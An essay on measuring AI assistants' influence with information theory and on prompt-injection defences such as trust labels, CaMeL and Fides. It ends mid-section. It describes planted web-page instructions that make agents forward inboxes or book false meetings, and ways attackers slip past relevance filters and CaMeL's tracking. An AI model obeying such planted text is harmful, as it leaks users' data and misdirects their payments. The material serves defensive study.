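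Defining semantic information by its effect on survival works well for organisms, but an AI assistant's survival is separate from its user's interests. An assistant that sends its user's inbox to a stranger keeps running, so the message that caused this contains no semantic information under the definition. One could replace the assistant's survival with the user's welfare, but then someone has to decide what counts as welfare, which is the judgement Kolchinsky and Wolpert hoped to avoid.

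The objection that bit counts ignore content is therefore correct for raw counts, and average counts can be especially misleading, as with the poisoned training documents. Each repair requires specifying what matters before counting bits.

### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

Suppose one assistant cancels a hiking trip when it reads a storm warning from the national weather service, and another cancels when it reads a sentence that a rival tour company hid on a web page. If each page appears half the time and fully determines the decision, mutual information, capacity and maximal leakage are all 1 bit for both assistants.

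All these measures depend only on how often each input occurs and how likely each output is after it. Those numbers are identical in the two cases, which differ only in the names of the inputs, so no formula of this kind could distinguish between them.

Assigning a value to each outcome distinguishes these two assistants, because the warning helps the user and the hidden sentence makes them lose a holiday. But the value of an outcome doesn't settle whether the influence was legitimate. A stranger's hidden instruction might move the user to a cheaper and better hotel, and a user is entitled to have the assistant send a message they will later regret. Legitimacy here depends on who had the right to decide, which is a fact about the people involved and can't be worked out from the channel's probabilities.

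Defenders of bits can reply that someone should sort the inputs before measuring them. Clarkson and Schneider's contamination does this by measuring the flow from untrusted inputs to trusted outputs. Sorting by source alone is too coarse, though. A weather service may properly influence whether the user goes hiking, but not who receives the user's mail. It is better to set permissions for each pair of source and decision, such as the weather service and hiking plans, and to measure the flow for each pair. For pairs that should have no flow, bits work as well as any other unit, because an absence of influence measures zero in all of them.

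The reply is weaker when an input is permitted to influence a decision. A hotel's website, for example, is allowed to influence which hotel the assistant books, and it could do so with accurate prices or with false claims about its rivals. Both could influence the booking by the same number of bits, so someone has to check the claims to tell them apart.

### Moving the boundary

A person playing a video game receives information through the screen and acts through the controller, so the boundary between player and game is clear. The boundary of an AI agent is often less obvious. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents built on language models as a learned core that exchanges symbols with an engineered runtime, the ordinary software around the model. Part of what controls the agent lies in the runtime. Brains, by contrast, embed prediction in layers of feedback that adjust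 to the consequences of action. Engineers can choose where control resides in an agent, and that choice involves trade-offs among autonomy, robustness and oversight.

The same behavior can give different counts of bits, depending on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose the runtime keeps an eight-bit notes file, and each day it deletes the oldest bit and adds a random one from a website. The model remembers nothing between days, but it reads the updated file and takes an action that depends on every bit. If the boundary encloses only the model, 8 bits enter each day and affect that day's action. If it encloses the model and the runtime, only 1 bit enters each day. If it also encloses the website, no bits enter.

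Nils Bertschinger and colleagues used information theory to measure how far a system determines its own behaviour. Their *Autonomy* (2008) takes the boundary as given and proposes

autonomy = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | history of the environment)

where Sₙ is the system's state at step n. This is the information that the system's present state gives about its next one, beyond what the environment's past already gives. For the model together with its notes file, the autonomy is zero. Seven of the eight bits survive from one day to the next, but they all came from the website within the last eight days, so its history already determines them.

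When a system fully controls its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues drop the condition, because the environment's history then only reflects what the system did. Without the condition, the figure in the example would be 7 bits. When the system and environment influence each other, they acknowledge that observation alone can't determine how much of the dependence to attribute to the system. They also concede that the boundary between system and environment, which they had taken for granted, is less straightforward than it seems.

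*The information theory of individuality* (2020), by David Krakauer and colleagues, including Bertschinger, turns the problem round and uses information to look for the boundary. Roughly, an individual is a part of the world that carries information about itself forward in time. One of their measures is

I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ)

where Eₙ is the environment's present state only. In the notes example, this is 0 bits for the model alone, since the file outside it already determines what the model will hold the next day. For the model and file together it is 7 bits, which supports the common-sense view that the notes are part of the agent.

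Yet the figure rises to 8 bits if the boundary also includes the website. Including a slowly changing encyclopedia could add millions more. Searching only for the highest score would therefore tend to bring anything that persists inside the boundary, so the searcher needs a way to weigh the bits retained against the size of the system. Krakauer and colleagues accept that individuality comes in degrees and can exist at several levels at once. That is reasonable in biology, where a cell, an animal and a colony may all qualify, but it leaves an auditor of AI systems without a unique boundary.

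A different approach is to say which routes across the boundary are the proper ones. Andrew Critch did this in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He divides the world into an interior V, an environment E and a boundary between them, which has an active part A that acts on the outside and a passive part P that receives things from it. Infiltration at one step is

I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

and he combines the steps into one figure. Because the formula conditions on P, it leaves out whatever arrives through the passive boundary and counts only information that gets past it. For a mail assistant whose passive boundary is its inbox, someone who secretly edits its memory causes infiltration.

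A prompt injection in an ordinary message adds nothing to Critch's measure, because the measure conditions on the contents of the inbox, which include the message. The measure therefore separates break-ins from normal input, which partly answers the complaint about legitimacy. But it misses the attacks that most concern users of such assistants, because those arrive as normal input.

The dependence on a boundary is less of a problem if each boundary corresponds to a definite question. In the notes example, the 8 bits measure how much the model depends on the file it reads each day, which matters to a developer worried about a corrupted disk. The 1 bit measures how much new information from the web reaches the deployed agent each day. For security, it is sensible to draw the boundary wherever outsiders can write. The notes file belongs outside the boundary if strangers can edit it directly.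 If only the agent can write to it, the file belongs inside, and the analyst has to follow the effect of each web page over later days.

### Queries and reachable states

*Entanglement* suggests other tools that might capture what mutual information misses. One is query complexity, the number of questions a solver has to ask about its input, in the worst case, to compute an answer. Suppose an assistant has ten invoices and must say whether any of them is overdue. An adversary who answers "not overdue" nine times can still choose either answer to the last question, so the assistant has to check all ten, and the query complexity is ten. Yet if each invoice is independently overdue with probability ½, the assistant's answer is almost always yes and has an entropy of only about 0.011 bits.

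The measure also fits an AI that chooses which parts of its input to read. Suppose an 11-bit input contains eight one-bit records and three bits that specify which record matters. The AI needs only four queries, three to find the record and one to read it. The essay notes that the unknown task plays the same role in minimum entanglement as the adversary who picks the hardest case does in complexity theory.

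Query complexity measures how much access a task requires, so it could show that an assistant has more access than it needs. It provides little information about how the returned content affects the assistant. A single query that opens a web page can bring in thousands of bits, including a planted instruction.

The essay also mentions distortion, a measure from voting theory of how much worse a group's decision can be when voters report rankings instead of how strongly they feel. Suppose 51 voters value option A at 0.51 and option B at 0.49, while 49 voters value B at 1 and A at 0. Each ranking takes one bit, and A wins the vote by 51 to 49, but A's total value is about 26 and B's is about 74. As in Howard's theory, the loss is measured in units of value, and it arises because the voters could not send the additional bits needed to report how strongly they felt.

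The reader who raised the point about pixels recommended reachability analysis, which comes from control theory, the mathematics of controlling systems such as cars and aircraft. It is used to work out whether a controller with certain inputs and actions can bring a system to a target state, or keep it out of a dangerous one. A car that can adjust its steering once a second may be unable to avoid another car that swerves towards it, while one that can adjust ten times a second may manage. The lowest rate that lets the car avoid the collision would then be the least connection the task needs.

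Someone replied that a car without sensors also passes this test, because some sequence of commands would take it safely across town. The car cannot know which sequence that is. The definition therefore needs to be stricter and require a single rule that uses only what the car has observed and works whatever the other drivers do.

With that condition, bits return. Suppose that without correction, any error in a car's position grows by a factor a at every step. A signal of R bits can divide the range of possible positions into at most 2^R parts, so the controller can keep the range from growing only if

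R ≥ log₂ a

If errors in a car's position double every tenth of a second, the controller needs at least 10 bits of information per second about where the car is. Control theorists call such results data-rate theorems. These theorems give the minimum information needed for a physically meaningful task, but they require equations for how the system moves.

In *Interface-bound agents #2*, the blogger billjackson7 applies similar ideas to how much harm an AI agent could do. He treats the agent as sensors, an input channel with a fixed rate in bits per second, processing of any power, an output channel with its own rate, and actuators. In *Interface bound agents #3*, he argues that the sensors limit how accurately the agent can estimate the state of the world, however much processing it has. He calls the work exploratory and probably wrong in some details. A narrow interface limits how finely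 an agent can observe and act, but the agent could still do great harm with a single output bit, for example by opening a dam.

Capacity is closely related to reachability. In a deterministic system, capacity depends on how many outputs an attacker can reach, while reachability is whether a particular dangerous state is among the results. If a stranger can make an assistant choose among 16 harmless colours, the assistant has 4 bits of capacity but no dangerous state within reach. An assistant that a stranger can make either forward the inbox or not has only 1 bit of capacity, but the stranger can reach a dangerous state.

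For security, reachability is more useful to know than a count of bits, but it is harder to determine. Engineers can write equations for a car's motion but have no comparable equations for an assistant with a browser and access to a bank account. They therefore have to search for dangerous states by testing, which can miss some, or remove the actions that lead to them.

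## Whether the quantities can be estimated from high-dimensional data

The probabilities are easy to write down for the mail assistant because its messages fall into two kinds. An auditor of a real assistant has only a sample of the messages, images and web pages it received and of what it did with them. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* favours Shannon's quantities over Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a text) because practical estimators exist for entropy and mutual information, whereas no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. But for long texts or images, these estimators can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

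### Why counting fails

The obvious method is to count how often each input, output and pair occurs, then put the frequencies into the formula. This works for two kinds of message and two actions, but it fails when inputs rarely repeat. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 different messages and the assistant's 1,000 different replies. Each message, reply and pair has a frequency of 1/1,000, so the formula gives log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits, even if the replies are shuffled among the messages.

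Collecting more messages doesn't solve this. At 2,400 bits per 1,000-character message, there are roughly 10⁷²² typical messages, so repeats remain rare in any feasible sample.

Images and other continuous data have a similar problem. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that an accurate estimate takes far more than (A/a)^K samples, where A is the width of each number's range, a is the scale on which the probabilities vary, and K is how many numbers the input and output contain together. If A/a = 10, then (A/a)^K is 100 for one number on each side and 10 billion for five on each side, and even a small image contains hundreds of numbers.

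### Estimators that avoid counting

In 2004 Alexander Kraskov, Harald Stögbauer and Peter Grassberger published an estimator, now known as KSG, that uses the distances between samples. For each input-output pair, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other pair. It then counts the samples whose input alone lies within that distance, n_x, and those whose output alone does, n_y. Roughly,

I(X;Y) ≈ average of log₂ [ kN / (n_x n_y) ]

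where N is the number of samples. If the input and output are strongly related, samples with similar inputs also have similar outputs, so both counts are small. With 10,000 samples and k = 5, counts of about 224 would suggest independence, and counts of 50 would suggest about 4.3 bits.

The KSG estimator needs samples that lie close together, but in high dimensions even the nearest neighbours are far apart. Abdelaleem and colleagues report that traditional methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions.

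Later estimators train a neural network, the critic, to distinguish real input-output pairs from mismatched ones. MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation), from 2018, is based on the bound

I(X;Y) ≥ E_real[ T(x,y) ] − ln E_mismatched[ e^T(x,y) ]

in nats, where T is the critic's score. The bound holds for every critic. It is exact if T is the logarithm of how many times more often a pair occurs than it would by chance, so training adjusts the critic to make the right side as large as possible.

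The exponential makes the estimate sensitive to rare pairs with high scores. Suppose one mismatched pair in a million has a score of 20 and all the others have a score of 0. The rare pair adds about 485 to the average of e^T, which raises the logarithm from 0 to about 6.2. An analyst with 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss that pair and report a value about 6.2 nats too high. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2020) proves that the variance of estimators such as MINE can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. It also finds that existing estimators violate basic properties of mutual information, including the data-processing inequality. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) also calls sample-based estimators brittle.

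InfoNCE, also from 2018, gives the critic a matching task. From a batch of N pairs, the critic has to pick out which of the N outputs belongs to each input:

I(X;Y) ≥ average of log₂ [ e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ( (1/N) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,yⱼ) ) ]

InfoNCE is much more stable, but with a batch of N pairs its estimate can't exceed log₂ N. This is because the numerator is one of the N terms in the sum, so the fraction can't exceed N. A batch of 1,024 pairs limits the estimate to 10 bits, even if the true value is 1,000 bits.

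Generative estimators learn the probabilities themselves. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, train one model to predict the output alone and another to predict it from the input. Each model's average value of −log₂ p(output) is an upper limit on the corresponding entropy, and the difference between the two averages estimates the mutual information. In a test with 128-dimensional data and a true value of 153 bits, this method gave 150 bits. MINE gave 50, and InfoNCE stopped at 7 because its batches had 128 pairs. (McAllester and Stratos had tuned every method's settings to come as close as possible to the true value, which nobody can do with real data.)

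On text, the method estimated 120 bits of mutual information for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences paired with their German translations. For shuffled pairs, where the true value is close to zero, it gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so these results show that subtracting one upper limit from another gives neither an upper nor a lower limit.

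Other generative estimators use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. MINDE, for example, compares how a network removes noise from one variable with and without access to the other. The more that access changes the network's corrections, the higher the estimate.

### What a sample can prove

InfoNCE's ceiling reflects a more general limit. McAllester and Stratos proved that if a method uses N samples to compute a lower bound on mutual information, and that bound holds with 99% confidence for any distribution, then the bound can't exceed the order of log N.

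The simplest proof concerns the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p‖q), which equals the mutual information when p describes real pairs and q describes mismatched ones. In this proof, an analyst knows p exactly but knows q only through N samples. Altering q slightly, so that each draw has a 1/N chance of coming from p instead, makes every pair at least 1/N times as likely as it is under p. The divergence of p from the altered distribution is therefore at most ln N.

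The analyst can't reliably detect this change, because with probability at least 1/4 none of the N draws comes from p, and the samples then look exactly like samples from q. The method has to be right for every distribution, so it must report at most ln N for the altered one. It must therefore usually report at most ln N for the original too, even if the true divergence is in the thousands. If the guarantee has 99% confidence, the method reports at most ln N for the original at least 96% of the time.

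Certifying 40 bits under this limit takes 2⁴⁰ samples, or about a trillion. For an analyst who has only the sampled pairs and knows none of the probabilities, McAllester and Stratos proved a looser limit of 2 ln N + 5 nats. Under the looser limit, certifying 40 bits takes at least about 86,000 samples, and certifying 200 bits takes at least about 10²⁹. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that the required sample size grows exponentially with the mutual information.

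These theorems mean that without assumptions about the data, nobody can prove from a feasible sample that a large estimate isn't too high. Such an estimate can still be correct, as the 150 bits in the 128-dimensional test show.

An experimenter who chooses the inputs can avoid the limit because they know the input distribution. Suppose an auditor puts a random 40-bit code on a web page, asks an assistant about the page, and checks whether the code can be recovered from the reply. If this works in all of 100 independent trials, the failure rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. By Fano's inequality, the reply then leaves at most about 1.4 bits of uncertainty about the code, so it carries at least about 38.6 of the 40 bits. A hundred trials are enough because the auditor knows that every code is equally likely and knows where to look for it in the reply.

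### How the estimators perform

To test an estimator, researchers need data whose mutual information is known. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, created such data in two ways. They started with simple variables whose mutual information was known and applied a reversible function to each variable separately, which made the data more complicated without changing the mutual information. They also paired real images that shared only a chosen feature. For example, if two images show the same digit but are otherwise unrelated, and all ten digits are equally common, their mutual information is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

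The tests covered nearest-neighbour methods, critics such as MINE and InfoNCE, and diffusion models. Foresti and colleagues concluded that there is "no universal winner". The table gives the estimation errors for one method of each kind in four of the image tests:

| Data | True value (nats) | KSG | MINE | MINDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs compressed to 16 numbers, paired by subject | 2.3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
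| Photographs compressed to 512 numbers, paired by subject | 2.3 | ran out of time | 0.02 | failed |
| Uncompressed digits, paired by digit | 2.3 | ran out of time | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Uncompressed digits, paired by brightness | 5.0 | ran out of time | 2.30 | 0.93 |

On simple low-dimensional data, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than critics and took far less computation. Diffusion models did better when the true value was high. With 64-dimensional Gaussian variables and 100,000 samples, MINDE estimated about 100 nats when the true value was 128. A certified bound from that many samples could not exceed roughly ln(100,000), or 11.5 nats. But MINDE's estimate fell to 50 nats when each number was rescaled to be uniformly distributed, even though the true value was still 128 because the rescaling is reversible.

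Foresti and colleagues also identify cases that are difficult for almost any method. In one, a single outcome dominates, as in the mail assistant's inbox. The contributions of individual messages in that inbox to the average have a standard deviation of about 0.66 bits, so an average over 100 messages has a typical error of 0.066 bits, almost as large as the true value of 0.081. There is also a 37% chance that none of the 100 messages contains the phrase, in which case the assistant does the same thing throughout the sample, whichever estimator is used.

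Abdelaleem and colleagues are more optimistic, provided that only a few dimensions carry the dependence between the variables. They generated ten pairs of related variables that shared 4 bits in total, then passed each side through a fixed random neural network that turned its ten numbers into 500. Neural estimators recovered the 4 bits from only 256 samples, fewer than the number of dimensions. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 pairs, the estimator recovered only part of them even with about 100,000 samples, and when they were spread over 500, it failed. Success depended on the number of dimensions that carried the dependence, not the number in the data.

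The method also includes checks for failure. Critics eventually memorize their training data, which inflates the estimate, so the analyst tracks the estimate on separate test data, finds the point in training where it peaks, and uses the training-data estimate from that point. The analyst repeats this procedure on halves, thirds and smaller fractions of the data. If the estimates change in a straight line as the fractions shrink, the analyst extends the line to estimate the value for unlimited data. If they don't, the analyst reports that the estimation failed.

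On 16,384 pairs of distorted images that shared only a digit, this gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, close to the true value of about 3.3. On noisy photographs, the estimates from a network trained from scratch were still rising at around 100,000 samples. When Abdelaleem and colleagues started from a network that could already recognise such images, the estimates settled quickly. Both research teams found that compressing the data first can help a lot, but Abdelaleem and colleagues warn that compressing each variable separately can discard what they have in common. For example, a summary of a web page's topic could leave out the one phrase that changes what an assistant does.

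An assistant that chooses among a few actions meets the low-dimension condition, because its choice depends on the page only through the probabilities of the actions, and k actions have only k − 1 free probabilities. The hard part is learning how those probabilities depend on the page, especially if a rare phrase changes them. A long reply that quotes the page may not meet the condition.

### What is easier for language models

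A language model removes much of this difficulty because it computes the probability of each possible next token. An auditor with access to these probabilities can calculate p(a|c,q), the probability of answer a given context c and question q, instead of estimating it from samples. The auditor then has to estimate only p(a|q), the average of p(a|c,q) over contexts. The susceptibility scores are calculated this way.

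With n sampled contexts, the estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ D( p(a|cᵢ,q) ‖ p̄(a) )

where p̄ is the average of the n answer distributions. Each distribution makes up 1/n of that average, so p(a|cᵢ,q) is never more than n times p̄(a), and no divergence exceeds log₂ n. For 600 contexts, the ceiling is about 9.2 bits.

This ceiling doesn't matter for a yes-no question, because the true value is at most 1 bit. If neither answer is rare, an estimate from 600 contexts is on average only about a thousandth of a bit too low. But suppose every page contains a random four-digit hexadecimal code and the model copies it. There are 65,536 equally likely codes, so the true value is 16 bits, and 600 pages still give an estimate of only about 9.2 bits.

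The estimate is too low on average for any number of contexts, because averaging over a sample tends to make the answers look less varied than they are. Leaving context cᵢ out of the average it is compared with gives an estimate that is too high on average. If the two estimates agree closely, the auditor has good reason to trust them. In the example with the codes, the higher estimate would be infinite because most codes appear on only one sampled page.

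Long answers take more computation because there are too many possible replies to add up all their probabilities. Instead, the auditor can sample replies and calculate each one's probability in every sampled context. With 600 contexts and one reply for each, this requires 360,000 calculations. The method is InfoNCE with the model's own log-probabilities in place of a trained critic, so its estimates have the same ceiling.

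Sampling also misses rare inputs. An input that occurs once in a million times has a 99.94% chance of being absent from 600 samples, and a 37% chance of being absent from a million. Missing it hardly changes the estimate of average influence, because the divergence for an input with probability p can't exceed log₂(1/p), so this input adds at most 0.00002 bits to the average. But it can affect capacity as much as the mail assistant's phrase did, so estimates from ordinary inputs are not evidence that capacity is low.

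### Infinite information and usable information

For continuous data, the true mutual information can be infinite. Suppose a network receives a random number between 0 and 1 and copies it exactly. If we divide the range into n equal bins, the mutual information between the binned input and output is log₂ n, which grows without limit as the bins shrink. McAllester and Stratos point out that the mutual information of continuous variables is the least upper bound of the values given by all possible choices of bins, so here it is infinite.

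The mutual information between input and output is infinite for most deterministic networks whose outputs vary continuously with their inputs. A finite estimate for such a network usually comes from the analyst's choice of bins or from added noise. For example, if a network's output is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for that same network is 3.3 bits when the added Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, 6.6 bits at 0.01, and 10 bits at 0.001.

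Text consists of discrete tokens, so the mutual information between a finite context and an answer is always finite. But if no two texts produce exactly the same internal state in a language model, the mutual information between text and state equals the entropy of the text, which includes details that never affect an answer.

In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that counts only what an observer with limited abilities can extract, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The analyst chooses a family V of predictors, such as all neural networks of a certain size, and defines

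usable information = min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f(Y) ] − min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f(Y|X) ]

V-information is how much better the best predictor in a family V performs when it can see X. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

Suppose an assistant has a decryption key and takes one of two actions, depending on an encrypted bit on a web page. The page determines the action, so the mutual information between them can be 1 bit. If no predictor in the family V can break the encryption, the usable information is practically zero. Decrypting the page raises the usable information to 1 bit. Ordinary mutual information can't increase this way, because processing the page can't add information about the action.

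Usable information is much easier to estimate. Once an analyst has trained a predictor, they can estimate its average loss on new data like any other average. If no single loss exceeds 20 bits, then by a formula in McAllester and Stratos's paper, 10,000 new samples give the average to within 0.27 bits with 95% confidence, whatever the dimension of the data. The measurements of how much agents' messages improved predictions were in effect estimates of usable information.

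But the result depends on the chosen family. In the encryption example, an auditor would report almost no influence, while an attacker with the key could choose the assistant's action every time. Usable information is therefore a good measure of what a given observer can learn or predict, but not an upper limit on control.

### Estimating influence over time

Directed information is harder to estimate than mutual information because it conditions on the whole history. A language model provides the probability of its next action given everything it has read. To get the probability given only its own past actions, the analyst has to average over all the messages that could have accompanied them. This is hard to do from data because the same long history almost never occurs twice, so estimators usually train a separate predictor for each of the two probabilities. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation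 Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) reports that there is still no consensus on how to estimate directed information from continuous data.

Estimates are rarely zero even when there is no influence, so researchers use a permutation test to decide whether an estimate is large enough to indicate influence. They shuffle the sender's sequence many times and recalculate the measure each time. If the original estimate is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, they conclude that the sender influences the receiver.

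This test can fail badly when behaviour changes over time. Suppose a newsletter arrives on 90% of days in the first half of a year and on 10% in the second half. Within each half, an assistant searches the web at the same rate as the newsletter arrives, but independently of it. Over the whole year, the mutual information between the two is still about 0.32 bits per day, because the time of year acts as a common cause, as the due date did for the reminders and payments. Shuffling the newsletter across the whole year removes almost all of this dependence, so the test wrongly indicates that the newsletter influences the assistant. Shuffling separately within each half preserves the dependence, so the original value no longer looks unusual compared with the shuffled ones.

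Papadopoulos and Psannis measured how often this happens with learning agents in two simulated games, a social dilemma and a coordination game. The agents chose mostly random actions at first and fewer as training went on. The researchers paired agents from separate runs that had never interacted, so every influence they detected was a false positive. They tested 2,000 pairs in each game with transfer entropy and 200 shuffles per pair. A sound test would flag about 5%:

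| Method | Social dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle across all of training | 100.00% | 99.95% |
| Drop the first 8,000 of 12,000 rounds, then shuffle | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Shuffle only within blocks of training time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

Ignoring small values wouldn't have solved the problem, because in a comparison on part of the data, a threshold high enough to remove every false positive would also have removed 21.7% of the real links. Shuffling within blocks still flagged 9.8% of unconnected pairs in a version of the social dilemma with four learners. Deployed assistants may have similar trends, for instance when a developer updates the model while the mix of incoming messages changes.

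### Cosine similarity in place of mutual information

Because mutual information is hard to estimate, some systems use a simpler quantity under the same name. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) describes a defence against prompt injection and is unrelated to the estimator called MINE. The defence splits retrieved text into short passages and converts each passage and the user's question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents meaning. It then keeps passages that are close to the question and to one another, which is meant to discard planted instructions on other subjects.

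Closeness to the question is measured by cosine similarity, s, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. To turn this into "mutual information", Phan and colleagues use

−½ log (1 − s²)

This is the correct formula for two Gaussian variables with correlation s. It converts a similarity of 0.6 to 0.32 bits and one of 0.8 to 0.74 bits.

The formula is meant for a correlation across many samples, but here it is applied to the cosine similarity of two fixed vectors, which have no mutual information in the usual sense. It also gives an infinite value if the vectors are identical, and the same value for similarities of 0.8 and −0.8. For positive similarities, it ranks passages exactly as cosine similarity does. Most importantly, it compares the passage with the question instead of with the model's output, so it doesn't measure how much the passage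 influences the model.

The defence can still work as a relevance filter. With Llama 3.1 70B on short documents, it reduced the average success rate of five kinds of attack from 70.5% to 0.6%. Ranking passages by cosine similarity alone reduced it to 7.6%. Much of the improvement seems to come from requiring the passages to be close to one another. In a test on a smaller model, removing that requirement raised the success rate from 0.5% to 12.0%.

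Phan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how the defence worked and planted two passages that matched the document's topic. These attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on short documents and 23.2% on long ones, where the share of questions answered correctly also fell from 89% to 65%. An attacker can write a harmful instruction that is relevant to the question, and cosine similarity does not detect the harm.

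## Limiting influence on language-model agents with labels and narrow outputs

Estimates of influence are unreliable for long texts, so engineers who protect agents usually don't measure what happens inside the language model. They assume an attacker may control anything the model writes after reading untrusted text, and they restrict what that output can do. These restrictions hold regardless of how the model works, but they also stop the agent from completing some legitimate tasks.

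### Trust labels

Computer scientists have attached labels to data in ordinary programs since the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to agents in a system called Fides. The simplest version labels every piece of data as either trusted or untrusted.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a supplier, and the assistant searches the mail for the invoice. The system labels the user's request trusted and the invoice untrusted. Anything it computes even partly from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. Before a payment, a check outside the model looks at the labels on the proposed call and its details, such as the account number, and blocks the call if any are untrusted. The check never reads the invoice, so an attacker can't get past it with clever wording.

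Labels can protect secrets in the same way. Each document's label lists the people who may read it, and the label on a summary of two documents lists only the people named on both. The assistant may send the summary only to those people.

An untrusted label shows that untrusted data could have influenced a result, but not by how many bits. A payment copied from an email and a payment that would have been the same without the email both get this label. A trusted label, by contrast, can guarantee zero bits of influence. If the tracking covers every route, changing the untrusted data never changes a trusted result, a property called noninterference.

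### Why a language model marks almost everything

In an ordinary program, an instruction that adds two prices reads only those two numbers, so the labels on other data don't change. A language model computes the probability of each next token from its whole context, so any word of an email in that context may affect any word of the reply. Costa and colleagues therefore give each response the combined label of everything in the context.

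The response then becomes part of the conversation, which the model reads again at the next step. An assistant that opens one newsletter about gardening can no longer make a payment in that conversation, even if the newsletter had no effect on it. This over-marking stops agents from completing many tasks. On the AgentDojo benchmark, with no attacks, an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o completed an average of 84% of tasks without label checks and 42% with them.

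In 2024 Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and colleagues proposed looking for a smaller set of passages that produces a similar response, then generating the response again from those passages alone. The new response can carry a less restrictive label because the model no longer reads the other passages. But the omitted passages may still have affected which ones the system kept.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

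Another remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this in 2023, and *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) developed it into a system called CaMeL. In CaMeL, a planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A separate reading model, which can't use tools, extracts information from emails and web pages when the program calls it.

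If the user wants to send a report to a colleague whose address is in the user's email, the program might search the email, use the reading model to extract the address, and send the report there. A planted instruction can't add a step to this program, but it can make the reading model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records before every tool call.

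Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, examined how much protection the separation gives by itself. AgentDojo's banking tasks give 144 pairs of a user's task and an attack. In 97 pairs, the attack needs an action that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so the separation usually defeats it without labels. In the other 47, the plan could contain every action the attack needs. A plan can also undo the separation. When the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, the planning model sometimes wrote a program that could carry out any instructions found there.

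CaMeL has no proof that its tracking covers every route information can take, and Garby and colleagues found two gaps. First, CaMeL marks a variable when a program changes it because of secret data, but not when the program leaves it unchanged, although the unchanged value can reveal just as much. Second, the code that retries after a failed attempt carries no labels. Whether a check blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal 1 bit, and enough attempts could reveal the whole secret. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a language designed for security, because features such as exceptions make strong guarantees difficult.

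The checks also greatly reduce how many tasks the system completes. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of 16 banking tasks. With the checks, it completed 37.5% of them with either model, compared with 67% for GPT-5.2 and 71% for MiMo-v2.5 without the checks.

### Fides: hidden data and restricted answers

Fides lets the agent plan as it goes instead of writing the whole program first. When a tool returns untrusted data, Fides stores it and shows the planning model only a name for it. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the content, so the conversation keeps its trusted label.

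Sometimes the next step depends on the content. Suppose the user wants any meeting request in the latest three emails added to the calendar. The planning model has a reading model check for such a request, and the system restricts the answer to yes or no. If the answer is yes, the reading model puts the date and names into another hidden variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without seeing its contents. The planning model therefore receives 1 bit from the emails. An attacker can still put a false meeting in the calendar, because the hidden variable contains details taken from the emails.

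Fides adds the type of each answer to its label. A developer can then allow a sensitive action to depend on an untrusted yes-or-no answer but not on untrusted free text.

For secrets, the guarantee is weaker than noninterference. Fides tracks where data moves, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. If a private email makes the agent book a taxi, the taxi firm learns something from the booking. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because full noninterference would forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. Their proof also assumes correct labels and leaves out signals such as timing.

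The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | Fides, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, Fides completed 50% of tasks, 8 percentage points more than the ordinary agent with checks but 34 points fewer than the one without. Some failures occurred because the model confused the names of hidden variables. With the o1 reasoning model, the lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points. Other failures were by design, such as refusing a payment because its instructions were in an untrusted file.

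The unprotected agent carried out 152 planted instructions, Fides without checks carried out 21, and Fides with checks carried out none. These counts exclude attacks that the benchmark scored as successful but Costa and colleagues judged harmless or outside their policies. The tested version did not restrict the form of the reading model's answers, because few AgentDojo tasks needed that restriction. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how well narrow answers work in practice.

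### How much a narrow output lets through

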